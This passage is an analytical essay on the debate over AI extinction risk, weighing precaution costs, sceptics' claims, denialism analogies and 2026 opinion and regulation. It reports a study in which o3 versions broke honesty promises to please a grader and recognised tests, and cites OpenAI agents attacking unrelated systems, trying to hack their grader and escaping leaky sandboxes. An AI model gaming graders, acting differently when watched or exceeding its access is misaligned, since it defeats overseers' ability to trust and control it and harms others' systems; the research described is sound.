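If the risk from AI were as low as that of LeCun's asteroid, which Tegmark reportedly put at 1 in 100 million, it would be ten million times lower than Tegmark's 10%. But the two figures may cover different periods. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen roughly once in 100 million years, so 1 in 100 million makes sense as a risk per year. Over a century, the risk is 1 in a million, which is 100,000 times lower than 10%.

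A rough calculation shows where precaution stops paying. It is worthwhile if

chance of extinction × share of that risk removed × loss > cost of the measure.

Suppose the loss is 8 billion lives valued at $1 million each, or $8 quadrillion. This estimate is conservative, since US agencies value a life at more than ten times as much and the figure excludes future generations. Suppose also that the measure removes a tenth of the risk.

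| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Most that the measure could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | $80 trillion |
| 1% | 80 million | $8 trillion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $8 million |

On these assumptions, a $1 billion research programme is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1 in 800,000. A pause that cost the world $10 trillion in lost benefits would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1.25%. So a person who puts the risk at 0.01%, the most LeCun has allowed, should reject the pause but support a large research effort. Someone who really believes the risk is 1 in 100 million should support almost no action.

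The least well-supported number here is the assumed one-tenth reduction in risk, because nobody knows how much a given policy would reduce it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, no probability of extinction is high enough to justify them. Much of the disagreement about a pause is about how policy would affect the risk, although people usually argue about the probability of extinction.

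Critics object that this reasoning would justify action against any imaginable catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor liken it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes belief in God worthwhile. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* makes the same comparison and gives an attack by superintelligent aliens as another example of a terrible event with no evidence behind it. The objection succeeds against anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss, perhaps because it would prevent all future lives, since any probability above zero would then justify any sacrifice to prevent it. If the loss is finite, some probabilities are too small to justify action, and 1 in 100 million is too small for nearly every purpose.

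Anyone can still invent a probability above the cut-off. Bengio's answer about the teapot helps because it points to something observable. Companies are spending heavily to build the thing that might be dangerous, and they are making progress, while there is no such effort to create the aliens. This is enough to distinguish AI from merely imaginable disasters, but not to tell whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%.

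The response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 is a useful precedent for acting on a small probability. The international warning network issues a notice when an asteroid more than about 10 metres wide has a 1% chance of hitting Earth. When the estimate for 2024 YR4 reached 3%, astronomers booked more telescope time rather than launching a rocket. The extra observations were inexpensive and settled the question. The nearest equivalent for AI is research on how AI systems behave, though it is unlikely to settle the question of extinction risk as neatly.

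LeCun argued in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that society accepts some misuse of the printing press and the internet because the benefits are overwhelming. He granted that weighing harms against benefits might fail for people who believe the risk from AI is existential, since for them "the trade-off is not a trade-off", but he called that belief a big jump.

### How the claims of 2023 have fared

LeCun told The Hub in 2023 that it was hard to get the top AI systems to run for an hour without crashing, so they would not take over the world "anytime soon". In the September column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mukunda argues against projecting such progress forward, because learning gets harder the more one knows. Even so, LeCun's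 remark about running for an hour is out of date.

LeCun also bet that autoregressive language models, which write by predicting one word at a time, would disappear within five years. He has until June 2028, but they still dominate the field. This forecast matters more than most because he called such models "intrinsically unsafe" and was reassured by his expectation that something more controllable would replace them. If autoregressive models reach human level first, his 2023 argument becomes a reason to worry.

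Yann LeCun has not become more worried. The headline of Forlini (2026) gives his position that October: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Later that month, he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, that progress would be gradual, and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He now said fine-tuning could keep language models from giving dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with calling them "intrinsically unsafe". He also said present AI only replays human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions, since AI research, the starting point of Good's intelligence explosion, consists largely of mathematics and software.

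Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun attributes recent incidents with rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes. This fits LeCun's view that safety is an engineering problem, since an engineer can fix a leaky sandbox. But in 2023 the sandbox was one of his reasons for confidence, and it is less reassuring if builders are still getting it wrong while the systems inside grow more capable.

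Mitchell's view has changed less, and it concerns the slightly different question of whether AI thinks as humans do. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation with Narayanan in March 2025, she said chatbots lack awareness of their own thinking and memory of their own experiences. She also suspected that efficient learning requires a body, though she called this an intuition without proof and admitted that the abilities of language-only models had surprised her. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she was still explaining why AI doesn't think or reason as humans do. She may well be right, but the case for danger doesn't depend on AI thinking like humans. Bengio told The Hub that AI would probably think differently from people, and that this is part of the danger because it makes the systems hard to predict.

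Her claim about agency has held up less well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the best evidence. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to get high scores from the grader. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

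To separate them, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed the two. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training. (The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, which means that the belief in an honest grader did most of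 the work.)

This differs from the CAPTCHA story, in which a person suggested every step. The researchers planted the beliefs, but nobody told the model to put the grader first. Mitchell could reply that "wanting" is the wrong word, and in 2025 she warned that terms such as "goals" and "beliefs" are vague. Højmark and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only how much the model's behaviour changes when its information about the grader changes. The result also bears on her argument about common sense, because in some runs the model's written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with what its developers intended, and the model still put the grader first.

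None of this shows that AI will cause extinction. Breaking a promise in a coding test is very different from seizing power, the o3 versions had no safety training, and the size of the effect varied between tasks. Extinction would also require a system that could defeat human efforts to stop it. The closest AI equivalent to an IPCC report is the second *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under Bengio's chairmanship and published in February 2026. It found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. It also recorded wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is, so it has no finding comparable to the IPCC's "unequivocal".

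Bayes' rule shows roughly how far such experiments should move a sceptic. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1%, and thinks this kind of misbehaviour had a 90% chance of appearing if AI is on course for disaster and a 50% chance if it isn't. Seeing it should nearly double their estimate, to about 1.8%, but reaching 10% would take several independent results of the same strength.

Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence of safety. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks the grader's approval will therefore do well on safety tests, but may behave differently when nobody is grading it. They also give examples of models recognising that an experiment was a test and choosing the answer that would look best. Astronomers did not have this problem with the asteroid 2024 YR4, because observing it did not change its orbit.

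## When dismissal counts as denial or complacency

In 2023 Tegmark complained of "denialism", a word with a fairly exact meaning in public health. Diethelm and McKee (2009), in *Denialism*, use the Hoofnagle brothers' definition, which is the use of rhetorical arguments "to give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none". Their examples include the claims that HIV does not cause AIDS and that smoking does not cause cancer. In each case scientists overwhelmingly reject the claim, but a few vocal people convince much of the public that the science is unsound or that scientists don't really agree.

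A strict reading of the definition excludes doubts about AI extinction, because researchers are far from agreement and the debate is real. The definition can cover narrower claims. Someone who says that no AI system has ever worked against its developers' intentions denies what experiments have shown, including tests in which versions of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise of honesty to satisfy a grader. LeCun and Mitchell take positions on an open question when they argue that superintelligence will be safe or is far off. A minister who gives speeches about the danger and then does nothing is complacent. All of these people might oppose the same bill, but more evidence wouldn't move the minister, who already accepts the danger.

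People who worry about AI disagree about whether "denier" is a fair name for those who don't. Those who defend the word argue that the worried side has little to prove. The 2023 statement on extinction risk calls only for governments to treat the risk as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, and anyone who rejects even that seems to be claiming to know that the risk is negligible. Those who object to the word argue that there is much less evidence about AI extinction than about climate change. Climate scientists have enough measurements that they should convince almost anyone, whatever their starting beliefs. So few observations bear on AI extinction that reasonable people who start from different assumptions can look at all of them and still disagree.

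The case against calling dismissal denial is better. Overconfidence is a fault, but it differs from rejecting a finding, and what should be a global priority is a policy judgement. The label also affects how scientists respond. Diethelm and McKee advise scientists who face denialists to stop debating the subject and expose their tactics instead, since denialists won't follow the rules of argument. That is sensible with tobacco companies, but with LeCun it would mean no longer answering his claim that engineers can make AI safe, even though that claim needs an answer.

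### The five marks of denialism

Diethelm and McKee list five techniques that denialists combine "in a concerted way": conspiracy claims, fake experts, selective evidence, impossible expectations of research, and bad logic.

Tobacco companies provide the clearest cases of fake experts. In 1974 an executive at R. J. Reynolds devised a system for scoring scientists by how much they supported the industry. In the 1980s Philip Morris set out to recruit sympathetic scientists, whom it called "Whitecoats", to dispute the harm from second-hand smoke, mostly through front organisations that hid their links to the industry. LeCun and Mitchell are not fake experts of this kind, since LeCun helped to develop AI and Mitchell has studied it for decades.

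Some people who dismiss the risk do make a conspiracy claim, that the fear of extinction is a sales pitch. It is reasonable to suspect a particular company of this. But the claim doesn't plausibly explain why Bengio, Hinton and hundreds of the academics in the AI Impacts surveys are worried, because far too many people would have to be taking part in the pitch.

Both sides select their evidence. Mitchell cites the failed AI predictions of the 1950s and 60s. Tegmark, in an interview with The Hub, cited researchers who thought in 2020 that AI was decades away from mastering language. Press reports about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA left out that a person had typed every prompt.

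Dismissing AI extinction risk most closely resembles denial when the sceptic demands proof. In the early 1990s Philip Morris promoted a standard for epidemiology under which an odds ratio of 2 or less would not count as strong evidence of harm. An odds ratio of 2 means that people exposed to something have twice the odds of disease. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by roughly a quarter, so an accurate study of it would have failed this standard however many people it included. A sceptic who will accept only an actual AI takeover as evidence has set a similar standard.

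One way to find out is to ask what lesser evidence would count. Before the Munk Debate, Griffiths asked LeCun what he would need to see to become concerned. LeCun talked about Hinton's change of mind and the desire to dominate, but didn't name anything that would concern him. Griffiths asked Tegmark the matching question, which of his opponents' arguments he found most credible. Tegmark didn't name one either, and talked about how attitudes to the risk were improving.

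Bad logic is too common to show that someone is a denier. It is a fallacy to say that AI is harmless because nobody has proved that it will kill everyone. Diethelm and McKee describe the same mistake in the claim that passive smoking must cause either every disease on a list or none of them. But they also count false analogies as bad logic, and the asteroid comparison is a false analogy if someone offers it as proof rather than satire.

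### Money and motive

Some dismissals of AI risk therefore have one or two of the marks. The concerted campaign is harder to find, and people who suspect one usually point to money. Tegmark cites Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Tegmark adds that most AI researchers, including those in safety and ethics, get funding from big technology companies or from charities backed by technology philanthropists.

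But Tegmark presents this as what a cynic would say, and he also offers "more innocent explanations". People find it hard to forecast exponential change or to fear what they have never experienced, and an immediate threat can distract them from a greater one. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe similar obstacles among the general public, including a tendency to avoid thoughts of death. Based partly on message tests with 1,063 people, they argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

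People need to show that a view is wrong before they can explain it as the product of bias. Mitchell also points to biases on the other side of the debate. She told The Hub that humans can't help projecting intelligence and goals onto a machine that talks, and she agreed that some AI researchers believe their own speculations too strongly because they want their work to matter.

In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, drew up a plan to recruit scientists to help persuade journalists, politicians and the public that global warming was too uncertain to justify controls on greenhouse gases. ExxonMobil publicly cast doubt on science that its own researchers had confirmed.

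Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call this the "Deny and Delay Playbook" and see signs of it in debates about AI. Their epigraph comes from *Don't Look Up*, in which the US president proposes to "sit tight and assess". They also print three calls for better evidence before anyone acts, with the subjects blacked out, and invite readers to guess the source of each. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against an AI safety bill in California.

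The three sound alike, but the evidence available at the time differed. The US Surgeon General had reported on the harm from smoking by 1965. Singer wrote five years before the IPCC found a "discernible" human influence on the climate, so there was some truth in his claim of uncertainty, which makes him the better precedent for AI. An industry can exploit real uncertainty as easily as invented uncertainty, and the resulting delay is just as harmful.

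Casper and colleagues also found undisclosed interests in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which argues that governments should have strong evidence before they adopt far-reaching rules. Five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had company ties that the article did not mention. The authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name those affiliations. This is bad practice, though much milder than the tobacco industry's secret recruitment of scientists. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

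The biggest difference from tobacco is that the heads of several leading AI companies say in public that their product could be catastrophic. This exposes them to the opposite accusation, that they exaggerate the danger. Mitchell told The Hub that claiming your system could destroy humanity is "great marketing". Warnings can also make a company look responsible, or help it get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

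Marketing doesn't explain where the worry came from. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) traces it to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and notes that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Marketing might still explain why companies repeat it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September 2026.

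None of this shows how large the risk is. ExxonMobil's scientists were right about warming even though they worked for an oil company. If a company would issue a warning whether or not it believed it, the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Motive matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as a company's account of its unreleased models, and very little for arguments that anyone can examine, such as LeCun's comparison with turbojets.

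### Mitchell's vaccine comparison

Mitchell appears to compare alarm about AI with calls to halt vaccines, which implies that the alarmed side is the one ignoring the science. A false alarm about a vaccine leads to deaths, and she had told The Hub that talk of extinction could "wipe out some of [AI's] potential benefits for humanity".

She is right that false alarms can be harmful. Diethelm and McKee describe a Lancet paper on 12 children that raised a possible link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Campaigners used it extensively even though 10 of its 13 authors retracted the suggestion. But researchers could refute that fear by comparing large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and finding no difference in autism. Nobody can make such a comparison for superintelligence, so the fear of it is unproven rather than refuted.

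Vaccines also have to pass safety trials before regulators license them, which is roughly the system Tegmark wants for AI. Mitchell's analogy is a good argument for trusting a technology that has passed such trials, but it gives little reason to trust one that hasn't undergone them.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics care less about whether the extinction scenarios are true than about what discussing them displaces. In 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public weighs such risks, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

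Tegmark replies that objecting to talk of extinction because it distracts from present harms is like refusing to discuss a real asteroid because it distracts from climate change. He adds that every other risk will stop mattering if humanity is extinct. His reply assumes that the extinction risk is real, and someone who thinks it negligible will consider any time spent on it wasted. Both sides can still ask whether discussing extinction reduces concern about present harms.

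Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. A control group read nothing. Each of the other participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

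The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one result from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

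The experiments suggest that reading about one danger doesn't push the other out of people's minds, at least in the next few minutes. They can't show whether officials, editors and funders have moved time and money from AI bias to extinction risk, which is the more serious version of the complaint. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes rightly says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

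### Who is looking up in 2026

Tegmark's picture of a world that denies or mocks the danger does not fit American opinion in late 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February.

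*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These answers don't show that most Americans fear extinction, since nearly as many wanted the government to put protecting workers first.

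Many people who build AI are worried too. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored them. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

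Amodei is a useful case because he used to oppose slowing down. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. As late as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained about people who had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A person can evidently take the danger seriously, reject a pause, and ask for slower progress once the evidence changes, a position that Tegmark's list of foolish replies to an asteroid doesn't include.

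The US government's response is mixed. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that his adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. But the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House has also advocated steps similar to his plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies.

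States have gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will require similar incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

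Casper and colleagues would class most of this as "process" regulation, which governs how developers work, rather than "substantive" regulation, which limits what they may do. They argue that ignorance about a risk can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. In February 2025 they found that the United States had only one of fifteen such measures in place, a national institute for AI safety, so the state laws are a real change. The laws are also lenient, with New York's largest fine for a first violation set at $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue that brings a developer under the law.

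In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for more, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that careful developers could do this. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

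A company that warns of a catastrophe while building the technology is not in denial, though it could still be complacent if it is doing too little. Amodei's defence is that if careful developers stopped, less careful ones would carry on. But he also admits that leading the race "accelerates the field", and his defence applies to one company, not the whole industry. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast and the heads of three leading developers have backed slowing down, yet Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer. It is fair to call that collective result complacency, even if no single developer could have prevented it.
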